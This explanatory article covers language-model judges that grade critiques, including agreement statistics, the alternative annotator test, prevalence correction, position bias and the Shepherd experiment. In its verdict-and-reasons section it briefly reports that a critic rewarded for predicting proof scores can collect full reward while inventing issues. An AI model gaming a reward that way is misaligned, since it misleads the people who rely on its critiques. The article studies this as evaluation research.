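# Language model judges as automated graders of critiques

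## What it means to grade a critique

A critique is a written account of what is wrong with an answer. Large language models now write critiques of essays, summaries, computer code and mathematical proofs, and other language models grade those critiques. Critiques are mainly used to help people notice mistakes they would otherwise miss and to help models revise answers. A critique can fail at both if it misses a fault, invents one, or buries a real fault under trivial ones, and a single critique can have several of these problems. Critiques therefore need to be graded, and at first paid human raters did this.

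### The four layers

Grading a critique involves four layers: a question, an answer to it, a critique of the answer, and a grade for the critique. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, set the layers out as tasks with inputs and outputs:

- answering: Q → A
- critiquing: Q, A → C
- grading the critique, which they call "helpfulness": Q, A, C → {Yes, No}

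The grader reads the question, the answer and the critique, then decides whether the critique is valid and helpful. In one study, people wrote the questions, a model wrote both the answers and the critiques, and paid labellers gave each critique a yes-or-no grade.

The critic is the model that writes the critique, and the judge is the model that grades it. A person who grades critiques is a human meta-rater. Human meta-raters still have a role when a judge does most of the grading, because researchers test a judge by measuring how closely its grades agree with human grades. Terms vary between papers. Work on mathematical proofs uses "verifier" for the critic and "meta-verifier" for the judge, while *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of how well models write critiques, calls the grade "meta-feedback".

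Some judges also receive a second critique of the same answer, called a reference critique, which the researchers take to be correct and complete. For their benchmark, Lan and colleagues had GPT-4 draft the reference critiques and human experts revise them. In reference-free grading, the judge receives only the question, the answer and the critique.

A recipe for home-made clay illustrates the layers. It comes from the training data of Shepherd, a critic that Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe. The question is how to make clay with cornstarch and baking soda. The answer is to add a cup of cornstarch to 1.5 cups of "baking power", add a cup of water to make a slurry, "look till it is the right consistency", then cool and mould it. A human annotator wrote in the critique that the answer has a wrong ingredient, because its writer probably meant baking powder but the recipe needs baking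 soda.

That fills three layers. To see what the fourth demands, suppose that three critics had written these (invented) critiques instead:

- The soda critique: "The answer is wrong. The question calls for baking soda, but the recipe lists 'baking power', presumably baking powder. Use 1.5 cups of baking soda."
- The water critique: "The answer is wrong. The recipe contains no water, so the powders will never bind. Add a cup of water."
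- The praise: "The answer is correct. It gives exact quantities, puts the steps in a sensible order and ends with a note on use. A clear recipe for a beginner."

To grade the soda critique, a grader must compare the ingredients in the question with those in the answer, and must know that baking powder and baking soda are different. The grader must also decide whether anything the critique leaves out matters. For example, "Look till it is the right consistency" is presumably a slip for "cook", which neither the critique nor Shepherd's annotator mentions. This omission probably doesn't matter much, since the next step is to let the mixture cool.

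The water critique is wrong, because the answer already includes the cup of water. A grader who doesn't reread the answer could miss this, since the critique gives a definite verdict, a reason and a practical fix. A reader who followed that fix would double the water and still use the wrong powder.

The error in the praise is harder to catch because only the opening ruling is false. The quantities are exact and the steps are in order, so a grader who checks each sentence against the recipe will find little to object to. To find the error, the grader has to go back to the question and work out what a correct answer would need. Critics also make the mistake of skipping this step. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 paper on setups in which a critic reviews another model's proposed answer, sorts critics' errors into endorsements of wrong answers and fabricated objections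 to right ones. In 85 to 100 per cent of the wrong endorsements, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer against that framing.

### The verdict and the reasons

Each of the clay critiques opens with a verdict on whether the answer as a whole is correct, and the rest of the critique gives the reasons. In other settings the verdict is a score. A grader can check only the verdict, in which case the soda and water critiques pass and the praise fails.

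Checking a critic's verdicts takes little work. Someone writes an answer key once, and a program compares each verdict with it, so nobody has to read the critic's reasons. Much of the testing of critics works this way. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), most benchmarks measure whether a verifier identifies errors correctly, and those for verifiers of final outputs measure accuracy against reference annotations.

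There is no such answer key for the reasons in a critique. Two critics can describe the same flaw in almost entirely different words, so comparing their text doesn't work. A list of known flaws helps, but a critic may find a real flaw that is missing from the list. False claims are harder to handle because nobody can list them in advance. If a critic wrongly says that the clay recipe contains no water, a key prepared for that recipe would probably not note that it does.

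Some critiques have a fixed form that a program can check. Saunders and colleagues also used synthetic tasks, one of which was adding two six-digit numbers. A critique had to name one wrong digit in the sum and give its correct value, and a short program could check whether it was valid. Another task was to find values that make a logical formula true, and a critique had to name a clause the answer failed to satisfy. Critiques written in free prose, such as those of summaries or recipes, need a reader to check them.

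The difference matters most when a critic learns from its grades. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the report on a model for mathematical proofs, explains that a critic rewarded for predicting the score experts gave a flawed proof can collect the full reward while hallucinating issues. Training with this reward can produce many critiques with the same fault as the water critique. The report's remedy is a second evaluation, "meta-verification", which checks whether the issues exist and whether they justify the score. An issue can exist without justifying the score. For example, a critic that rejected the whole clay recipe because of the word "look" would have found a real slip, but one far too small to justify the rejection.

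An answer key can also mislead if it and the critic's verdict are about different things, as is often the case with long answers. *Digital Socrates* (Gu, Tafjord and Clark, 2023) studied critiques of the explanations that models give for their answers to multiple-choice questions. When the models answered correctly, 13 per cent of their explanations still had a significant flaw, such as a false fact. A critic that objects to such an explanation is right, but a grader using a key that holds only the correct option would mark the objection as a mistake.

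Some questions have no answer key because nobody knows the answer or can check it in reasonable time. For these, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines an answer as correct if a given set of critics, against a verifier with a limited budget, produces no valid critique of it. Evaluators then use graded critiques to decide which answers to accept, rather than using known answers to check critics, so a poor grader corrupts the verdicts as well as the reasons for them. The definition is also explicitly relative to the set of critics, since stronger critics might find errors that weaker ones miss.

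### What a grade may cover

Suppose one critique of a faulty program correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, while another makes two minor quibbles, both accurate. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) raise this case in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paper on CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for computer code. The first critique is arguably more useful, despite its false claim. If raters were asked only about overall quality, each would have to decide alone how to weigh the bug found against the false claim, so the researchers split the grade into parts. Contractors used seven-point scales to rate whether a critique pointed out a particular known bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained a "fake problem", and how concise it was. They then gave an overall rating relative to the other critiques of the same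 code.

There is a trade-off between making only true claims and finding every flaw. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims are more likely to catch a bug, but that longer critiques are also more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks. They compare the two qualities to precision (the share of a critic's claims that are true) and recall (the share of the real flaws that it finds), and they say that the right balance is not obvious. Anyone who reduces a grade to one number chooses a balance between the two, even if unintentionally.

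The scoring guide of *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) has separate grades for a critique's correctness, strength and clarity. Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is correct, from 0 to 1. Adding a significantly wrong claim to a good critique will typically lower its correctness but not its strength. Under the guide, an argument that a claim is false should generally score much better than a remark that the claim lacks justification.

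Counting the flaws a critique covers means little without weighing their severity, since a critic can list ten flaws and miss the one that ruins the answer. Saunders and colleagues had labellers mark flaws as minor, medium, major or critical. They intended each level to be about twice as severe as the one before, which makes a critical flaw about eight times as bad as a minor one. In the clay recipe, the wrong powder would rank near the top of this scale and the misspelt "cook" near the bottom.

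Another criterion is usable advice. Gu and colleagues make it part of the critique itself, which has five parts: a statement that locates the main flaw, the type of flaw, a general suggestion aimed at the misconception behind it, a specific suggestion for this answer, and a score for the explanation. The guidelines for Shepherd's annotators include examples of inadequate critiques. One is just the correction "48/2=24", which is true but gives no justification. Another is just "Missing steps", which doesn't indicate where the steps are missing.

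Grading the clay critiques on Shepherd's 1-to-7 scale shows how much these choices matter. Wang and colleagues tell the grader to check the verdict first and give 1 to 3 if it is incorrect or 4 to 7 if it is correct. The soda critique earns a 7 because it highlights the most important error and gives actionable advice. The praise gets a 2. The water critique gets a 5, the score for feedback that misses the important errors but clearly confirms that the answer is wrong. It scores in the upper half of the scale because none of the seven levels covers invented flaws. The same critique would do badly on two parts of the CriticGPT form, since it misses a severe problem and includes a fake one.

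### From human raters to model judges

Human raters graded critiques first, and this took a lot of labour. The data that Saunders and colleagues used to train and test their summarisation models contain more than 46,000 human judgements of whether a critique was helpful. Collecting ratings for CriticGPT took several months, and a second, more experienced worker reviewed a sample of each contractor's tasks. Gu and colleagues needed three annotators for each of 810 critiques in their evaluation, and they call reliance on human annotation "labor-intensive and expensive".

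A human reference critique has to be written by hand, which takes even more time and money. CriticGPT's contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique. Shepherd's annotators worked for a specialist vendor that quoted eight dollars per example.

Paying raters does not ensure that they have the expertise they need. The CriticGPT contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, but some still lacked knowledge that a task required, such as familiarity with a particular software library. Wang and colleagues give an example from chemistry. A question asks why elderly people have a strong body odour, the answer attributes it to a compound called nonenal, and the critique corrects this to nonanal. The encyclopaedia passage printed beside the critique mentions one study that points to 2-nonenal and another that failed to detect 2-nonenal but found raised levels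 of nonanal. A careful rater could spend an hour on this and still be unsure whether the correction is right.

People can also be swayed by the verdict. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports on how people read models' explanations of moral judgements. Their trust in an explanation was more closely related to whether they agreed with its conclusion than to whether they detected errors in its reasoning, and they noticed omissions less reliably than contradictions or fabrications. Moral explanations are not critiques, so the result applies only by analogy, but the flaw in the praise of the clay recipe is also an omission. When CriticGPT's contractors compared two critiques, they often disagreed about which was better overall, and they agreed more when they had a description of a known bug.

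Raters also have to repeat this work for each new critic, because each one writes critiques that no rater has seen, whereas the same answer key can be used for every critic. Lan and colleagues evaluated 35 models, and a critic in training writes new critiques at every step.

Models gradually began to do some of the grading. Saunders and colleagues trained their model to predict whether labellers would say yes or no when asked if a critique was helpful. From the probabilities the model gave each answer, they calculated a helpfulness score, Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]), and used it to sort critiques before showing them to people. A year later, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same written instructions as their human raters, without training it for the task. In the CriticGPT work, McAleese and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of contractors for some comparisons. When one variant of the critic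 did very poorly under GPT-4's grades, they presented no human ratings of it.

A judge can grade a critique in three ways. It can score a single critique, as on Shepherd's scale. It can read two critiques of the same answer and choose the better one, sometimes with "neither" as an option. Or it can compare the critique with a reference, as in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), where a model grades a critic's analysis of a proof by its agreement with the experts' findings.

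## How agreement with human raters is measured

Several statistics can measure how closely a judge's grades match those of human meta-raters, and the same judge can do well on one and badly on another.

### Raw agreement, kappa and correlation

Suppose a human and a judge each pass or fail the same 100 critiques. The human passes 80 and the judge passes 90. They pass the same 75 and fail the same 5.

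| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Human fails | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of critiques that get the same grade from the judge and the human rater. Here both pass 75 of the 100 critiques and both fail 5, so raw agreement is 80 per cent. A judge that passed every critique without reading any would also score 80 per cent, because the human rater passed 80 of them. Raw agreement doesn't show how much of the match comes from both sides passing most critiques.

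Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. If the human and the judge graded at random but kept their pass rates, both would pass 0.80 × 0.90 = 72 per cent of the critiques and both would fail 0.20 × 0.10 = 2 per cent, which makes 74 per cent agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was available above chance:

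κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passes everything would get 0. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges of answers and used a conventional scale on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". When grades have more than two levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a large disagreement more than a small one.

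Kappa doesn't show which way a judge errs. The judge in the table wrongly fails only 5 of the 80 good critiques but wrongly passes 15 of the 20 bad ones, so it is a poor tool for catching bad critiques. Kappa also depends on the share of good critiques in the sample. A judge that correctly grades 90 per cent of good critiques and 90 per cent of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the critiques are good, but only 0.43 if 95 per cent are. Two papers can therefore report very different kappas for judges that make mistakes equally often.

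Spearman correlation ranks the critiques by the human's scores and again by the judge's scores, then measures how similar the two rankings are. If no scores tie, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of critiques and d is the difference between a critique's two ranks. The result ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order.

Spearman correlation does not show whether a judge's scores are at the same level as a human's. Suppose that a human gives four critiques 2, 3, 4 and 5 on Shepherd's 1-to-7 scale and a judge gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is 1, even though the judge scores every critique two points higher. On that scale, scores of 4 and above are for critiques with the right verdict, so the judge has accepted two critiques whose verdicts the human considered wrong. Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight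 line, also misses a constant shift. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with the human scores is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45.

### The human ceiling

Whether a kappa of 0.6 is good depends on how much people agree with each other on the same task, a limit often called the human ceiling. In Han and colleagues' study, three annotators scored each of 1,994 answers against a reference answer, and the average kappa between two annotators was 0.80. A judge with a kappa of 0.6 on that task would be clearly worse than a person.

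On other tasks, human raters agree with each other much less, which limits how closely a judge can match them. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, cites a study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams in German law. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42 per cent of grades fell within a point of the answer's mean. A judge that missed the mean by two points would not be unusual among these graders.

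The rate at which experts agree with each other about code review comments gives a ceiling for the agreement to expect from a judge of critiques. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three experts sorted 60 model-written comments on code into those that identified a known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise. Any two experts gave the same label to between 48 and 75 per cent of the comments, depending on the pair. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the majority of the experts on 71.7 per cent.

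A majority vote is a steadier target than one person's opinion, so these figures don't show that the judge is as good as the best pair of experts. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual annotators also disagree with the majority label, so even a human would not get a perfect score against it. Comparing the judge with one expert at a time is fairer. Its highest agreement was 72 per cent, with the expert who also agreed most with the other two. The judge matched all three experts on 28 per cent of the comments.

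A judge can agree with human raters more than they agree with each other, so "ceiling" is a slightly misleading word for the level of human agreement. Suppose that two people each mislabel 10 per cent of critiques, independently of each other. They will agree on 82 per cent (both right on 81 per cent, both wrong on 1 per cent), while a judge that makes no mistakes will agree with each of them on 90 per cent. Han and colleagues found four judges whose agreement with the annotators was unusually high compared with the annotators' agreement with each other, which they caution could reflect greater reliability or an oversimplified way of grading.

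### Ranking critics and grading single critiques

Researchers often want to know which critic is best, and a judge that is unreliable on single critiques can still rank critics correctly. The judge in the table passes 93.75 per cent of good critiques (75 of 80) and 75 per cent of bad ones (15 of 20). Suppose it grades three critics whose critiques deserve to pass 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the time. If it errs at the same rates on each critic, it will pass 82.5, 86.25 and 90 per cent of their critiques. This ranking is correct, so the Spearman correlation across the critics is 1.

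The judge's mistakes average out because they affect each critic equally. But they also shrink gaps of 20 points to less than 4, so a researcher needs many critiques to detect the difference. With 100 critiques per critic, the standard error of the difference between two pass rates is more than 4 points, so the judge could easily rank two of the three critics in the wrong order. Rankings are also easier to reproduce when the critics differ a lot in ability, so a high correlation partly reflects which critics the researchers chose.

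In the legal benchmark, Nagl and colleagues ranked 12 systems with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and then again with five other judges. The new rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with the original. On single solutions, GPT-5.4-mini's score differed from the average human score by 10.8 points out of 100. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the correlations measure agreement between judges rather than with people, but they show that a ranking can be stable even when individual scores are rough.

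Pereira and colleagues gave the same code-review comments to three judges and found that the judges agreed on the direction of differences but not on their size. Under all three judges, each of the four critic models tested had a higher detection rate after revising its own first drafts. But the share of GPT-5-mini's first-draft comments rated useful was 96 per cent under GPT-5.4, 75 per cent under Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 37 per cent under DeepSeek V4 Flash. A software team that required more than 70 per cent useful comments would therefore accept this critic under the first two judges and reject it under the third. The researchers advise comparing critics only under the same judge.

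Someone deciding whether to show a user a particular critique needs to know how well the judge agrees with human raters on individual critiques. Rankings of critics don't help with that decision, and a paper that reports only a correlation across critics doesn't provide the agreement figure needed.

### The alternative annotator test

None of these statistics comes with a rule for how high is high enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result, which shows whether a judge can replace a randomly drawn human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. With three meta-raters called A, B and C, it works like this:

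1. Set A's grades aside and keep those of B and C.
2. For each critique, see whether A or the judge comes closer to B and C. If B, C and the judge pass a critique that A fails, the judge is closer. If A and the judge give the same grade, they tie and both get credit.
3. Calculate the share of critiques on which the judge did at least as well as A, and the share on which A did at least as well as the judge.
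4. Run a significance test of whether the judge's share is higher than A's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Do the same for B and C, correct for having run several tests, and count how many of the three the judge beat. The judge passes if this "winning rate" is at least 0.5.

The test includes the allowance ε because a judge costs less than a person, so users may accept slightly worse grades from it. A larger ε makes the test easier to pass. Nagl and colleagues use the values Calderon and colleagues recommend, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.20 for experts. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

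The test requires the same people to grade every item, which is hard to arrange when each critique takes a long time to grade. Omar and colleagues developed a version without that requirement. It repeatedly draws a small panel of human grades for each item, replaces one with the judge's grade, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, the judge may raise disagreement by no more than 10 per cent. Of 201 judge-dataset pairings, 71 passed, or 95 if each judge used its best prompt. The result depended mainly on the task, so a judge that has passed on one task needs testing again on another.

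A judge may also need testing again when the texts it grades come from a new source. The clearest sign of this is a result from Nagl and colleagues, although their judges graded answers, not critiques. The answers were 45 written solutions to German law cases, 15 from models and 30 from people, some of whom had used AI. Three of the five reviewers graded each solution without knowing its source, and the expert who had devised the case graded it as well. One version of the test used the expert's grade as the only reference and measured the judge's winning rate, which is the share of the five reviewers it could match or beat. GPT-5.4-mini had a winning rate of 0.60 on the human-written solutions, which is a pass, and 0.00 on the model-written ones.

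This result comes from a small sample. With five reviewers, the winning rate changes in steps of 0.20, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for this judge's rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95. The method also requires evidence that a judge is good enough, so with only 15 model-written solutions, a score of zero could partly reflect a lack of data. However, other results also suggest that judges agree less with reviewers on model-written solutions. This judge's correlation with the reviewers was 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.64 on model-written ones, and the winning rate dropped for all six judges tested. Since critics are models, a judge validated on human-written critiques would at least need to be checked again on model-written ones.

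Pereira and colleagues applied the test to critiques, using the 60 code-review comments. The judge beat none of the three experts with ε at 0.20 or below, two at 0.30, and all three at 0.50. They conclude that the judge can justifiably replace an individual expert if the cost of expert labour is set at 0.30 or more. That allowance is generous, because it lets a judge beat an expert whose share of comments is almost 30 percentage points higher. The judge fails at 0.20, the value that Nagl and colleagues used for an expert reference.

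### Judges that match critiques to known defects

Judging a critique is easier if the judge knows what the critic was supposed to find. Several recent benchmarks start from code or a scientific paper with a known error, have a critic review it, and ask a judge whether any of the critic's comments describe that error. Pereira and colleagues used 174 proposed code changes, each of which introduced a bug that developers later fixed. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,269 code-review tasks in which reviewers and programmers exchanged several rounds of comments and revisions, along with a list of the defects that the human reviewers raised.

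*FLAWS* (2025) and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describe benchmarks made by inserting errors into scientific papers. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) instead uses errors that the papers' own authors had described. Because hiring experts in every field would cost too much, its researchers used language models from several companies as judges. Each judge could grade a reported problem several times, and its most frequent answer counted. This reduces the effect of a judge's random errors, but not of mistakes it makes every time.

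The checks on the other four benchmarks differ a good deal:

| Benchmark | Grades for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | 60 comments, three experts | Judge matches the majority on 71.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 10% of the models' comments, four senior developers | Weighted kappa of 0.67 to 0.73 for three judges |
| *FLAWS* | Reviews of 20 papers, inspected by hand | Closest match when the judge works alongside a text-similarity measure |
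| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | About 2,000 pairs of verdicts in each of two fields, all from judges | Correlation of 0.90 to 0.93 between judges |

Zheng and colleagues' study is the most useful for choosing a method, because they tried several on the same comments. Measures that count words shared with a reference comment had weighted kappas of only 0.21 and 0.27 with the developers' labels. Judges that scored each comment's general quality had kappas of 0.55 to 0.60, and judges that checked it against a specific known defect had 0.67 to 0.73. Part of the gap between the two kinds of judge arises because the developers labelled whether comments identified the defect, while the general-quality judges scored usefulness and clarity.

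*Auditing AI peer reviewers* shows how much the judges depend on having an answer key. Its judges agreed closely on whether a review had found an inserted error. When they had to decide whether some other criticism of an unaltered paper was a real problem or a false alarm, the correlation between them fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. At least one judge must be wrong when they disagree, though they can also agree on a wrong answer. The code-review judges likewise disagreed widely about how many of GPT-5-mini's first-draft comments were useful, but all estimated that it had found between 21 and 26 per cent of the known bugs.

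Pereira and colleagues' human check covers one judge and one critic, which wrote about 1,600 comments. Sampling error alone gives the 71.7 per cent figure a margin of roughly 11 points either way. Most of the judge's mistakes were to grade a comment as merely a valid suggestion when it had identified the known bug, so the benchmark may understate how many bugs critics find. The judge and the model that wrote the bug descriptions are from the same family, which the researchers acknowledge may favour comments with similar wording.

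### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A sample of human-graded critiques can do more than show how often a judge is wrong. It can also be used to correct the judge's results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs two figures, both of which come from the table of 100 critiques:

- Sensitivity is the share of good critiques that the judge passes: 75 / 80 = 0.9375.
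- Specificity is the share of bad critiques that the judge fails: 5 / 20 = 0.25.

The critiques that a judge passes are a mixture of good ones that it rightly passes and bad ones that it wrongly passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this as an equation and solves it for the true pass rate:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

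true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge now grades a new critic and passes 85 per cent of its critiques. The corrected rate is (0.85 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.9375 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.1875, or 53 per cent. The correction is large because this judge would pass 75 per cent of the critiques from a critic that wrote only bad ones, and about 94 per cent from a perfect critic. The observed 85 per cent is just over halfway between those two rates.

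The correction applies only to the overall rate and can't identify which of the passed critiques are bad. It is also sensitive to small errors when the judge is weak. The estimate of specificity rests on 20 bad critiques, of which the judge caught 5. If it had caught 4, the corrected rate would be 36 per cent, and if it had caught 6, it would be 63 per cent. The result varies this much because the formula divides by 0.1875, which multiplies any error in the observed rate by more than five. An observed rate of 70 per cent would even produce a negative true rate, which would suggest that the error rates don't apply to the new critic.

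The method assumes that the judge errs equally often on the new critic as on the critiques in the labelled sample. This is doubtful, because a stronger critic may make subtler mistakes, which the judge misses more often, and Nagl and colleagues' results suggest that a judge's accuracy can change with the kind of author. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines the reuse of one labelled sample for several models. If the judge's error rates differ between the models, the correction can itself introduce a bias, which grows as the denominator shrinks, and a comparison of two models can rank the worse one higher.

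Suppose that 60 per cent of one critic's critiques are good and 50 per cent of another's. The second critic's bad critiques are more persuasive, so the judge catches only 10 per cent of them, compared with 25 per cent of the first critic's. The judge will then pass 86 per cent of the first critic's critiques and 92 per cent of the second's. Correcting both pass rates with the shared error rates gives 60 and 90 per cent. The first critic is 10 points better, but the judge's pass rates put it 6 points behind, and the correction puts it 30 points behind. The safeguard is to have people grade a sample of each critic's work, though this requires some of the human grading that the judge was meant to replace.

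### When the raters cannot see the flaw

All the measures so far count the human grades as correct. Suppose three meta-raters grade the praise of the clay recipe, and all three pass it because they don't know that baking soda and baking powder are different. A judge that distinguishes the two and fails the praise will lower its raw agreement, its kappa and its chance of passing the alternative annotator test, while a judge that makes the raters' mistake will get full marks. The mistake won't show up in the human ceiling either, because the raters agree with each other perfectly.

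Calderon and colleagues designed their test for cases without authoritative grades, which it approximates with the annotators' collective view. This works when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. Omar and colleagues recommend using their version of the test only where a chance-corrected measure of agreement between people is at least 0.2. This threshold excludes tasks where the human grades are mostly noise, but not tasks where everyone misses the same thing.

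Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, because judges with a shared bias can agree and still be inaccurate. For this reason, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between judges only to discard weak candidates. In the study, five judges graded the feedback that two small coaching models wrote on model-generated dental hygiene scenarios. No dental hygiene expert has graded any of that feedback yet. As a final step, the paper proposes that experts grade it without seeing the judges' scores. A judge would then qualify if it agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

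Raters need less expertise when the defect is already known, because recognising a bug from a description is easier than discovering it. But the description helps only with that defect. One comment in Pereira and colleagues' human-graded sample warned that some code would fail on versions of Python older than 2.7, and the human label was "noise". To judge that comment, a rater has to know which versions the project supported at the time, and the description of the known bug, which concerned database indexes, doesn't include that information.

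When few people have the necessary knowledge, one expert's grades can be a better reference than the majority view of several non-experts. Nagl and colleagues did something similar, measuring both the judge and the reviewers against the expert who had devised each case. But this method treats the expert's mistakes and preferences as correct, and without a second expert there is no way to tell how large they are.

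## Grading without a reference

Few answers come with a reference critique. Without one, a judge can score a single critique (an absolute score) or choose between two critiques of the same answer (a pairwise comparison).

### Scores and choices

An absolute score needs a scale that defines each number. If judges are told only to give a score from 1 to 7, one may give a 5 to any polite critique while another gives it only to critiques that find a real fault. Shepherd's scale describes each score in a sentence or two and reserves the top four scores for critiques with the right verdict.

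Absolute scores can be unstable and too high. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts, sampling ten ratings at a time. The ratings changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to most answers seeming strong in isolation. Critiques are usually fluent too, so their scores could easily have the same problems.

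A scale with more levels doesn't reliably make a judge more accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two judges decide whether answers met set criteria, either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. The 0 to 10 scale made the stronger judge less accurate in all four settings tested and the weaker one more accurate in three of the four. It also made repeated judgements more consistent in seven of the eight combinations of judge and setting. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority vote of three larger models, not with people.

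A pairwise comparison needs no scale, and each critique can point the judge to something the other missed. A judge that reads only the praise of the clay recipe may overlook the powder, but if the soda critique is next to it, the judge has a specific claim to check. The comparison doesn't help with a fault that both critiques miss. A critique can also win without being good. The water critique could beat the praise because its verdict is right, even though its advice would spoil the clay.

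Pairwise judges also have position bias, a tendency to favour a critique because of where it appears in the prompt. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges' decisions depended on the order of the candidates even when their quality was the same. If two critics are equally good but the judge picks the first critique 70 per cent of the time, a critic that always comes first will win 70 per cent of the comparisons. If the judge sees every pair in both orders, each critic wins half.

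Showing the judge both orders also reveals which individual choices flip, and researchers can then count these as ties. *BabelJudge* (2026) did this with a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, in four languages. In Swahili, the judge made the same choice in both orders only 48 per cent of the time, about what chance would give. Yet the paper rates the judge's position bias as acceptable in all four languages, so a judge can look balanced on average even when many of its choices depend on the order.

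This control requires more grading. Grading four critics takes four absolute scores per answer, but comparing all six pairs in both orders takes 12 comparisons. With 14 critics, it takes 14 scores or 182 comparisons.

### The Shepherd experiment

In 2023, Wang and colleagues used both formats to compare Shepherd with three other critics. Two of these, Alpaca and SelFee, were the same size as Shepherd, with seven billion parameters, and the third was ChatGPT. The test set had 352 questions with answers, 50 from each of six public datasets and 52 from Reddit posts too recent for ChatGPT to have trained on. GPT-4 and human raters scored the critiques on the same 1-to-7 scale:

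| Critic | GPT-4 | Humans, average as printed | Humans, mean of the seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 4.69 | 2.91 | 2.82 |
| SelFee | 5.49 | 3.84 | 3.60 |
| ChatGPT | 6.25 | 4.59 | 4.31 |
| Shepherd | 5.37 | 4.41 | 4.55 |

The last two columns should match, but they don't. ChatGPT's printed average of 4.59 exceeds its highest score on any single dataset, 4.56, so no weighting of the datasets could produce it. The humans' preferred critic depends on which figures are used. ChatGPT leads in the printed averages, and the paper describes it as generally better on the public datasets, but Shepherd has the higher individual score on five of those six. Either the averages or the individual scores must contain errors, and the paper gives no way to tell which. The comparisons below hold with either column.

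GPT-4 was much more lenient than the human raters. Alpaca tended to praise every answer, good or bad, and the humans gave most of its critiques a 2, the score for a wrong verdict. GPT-4 gave Alpaca's critiques an average of 4.69, which would mean that a typical one had the right verdict.

GPT-4 ranked the critics incorrectly because it was more lenient to some than to others. It scored Alpaca, SelFee and ChatGPT between 1.6 and 2 points higher than the humans did, and Shepherd less than one point higher. This put SelFee above Shepherd, although the humans had preferred Shepherd on all seven datasets. Wang and colleagues found that SelFee often made minor, general suggestions, such as adding more examples to an answer that already had plenty. GPT-4 routinely gave these critiques high scores, while the human raters were rarely fooled by them.

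The pairwise results were closer. These are the shares of comparisons that Shepherd won:

| Shepherd against | GPT-4 | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| SelFee | 53.0% | 59.7% |
| ChatGPT | 56.0% | 49.6% |

On average, GPT-4 and the humans both preferred Shepherd to Alpaca and SelFee, and neither found much difference between Shepherd and ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend pairwise comparison. But GPT-4 and the humans disagreed more on individual datasets. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, Shepherd beat ChatGPT in 66 per cent of comparisons according to GPT-4 and 43 per cent according to the humans. That dataset has only 50 questions, so chance could explain some of the gap.

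GPT-4's own rankings also changed with the format. ChatGPT was almost a point ahead of Shepherd on the scale but lost more comparisons to it than it won. One possible reason is that the scale starts with the verdict, while the pairwise instructions don't mention it and have GPT-4 judge which critique can point out key errors or provide constructive suggestions. According to the human scores, Shepherd wrote more critiques with very helpful suggestions than ChatGPT did, but also more with wrong verdicts, so leaving out the verdict could favour Shepherd.

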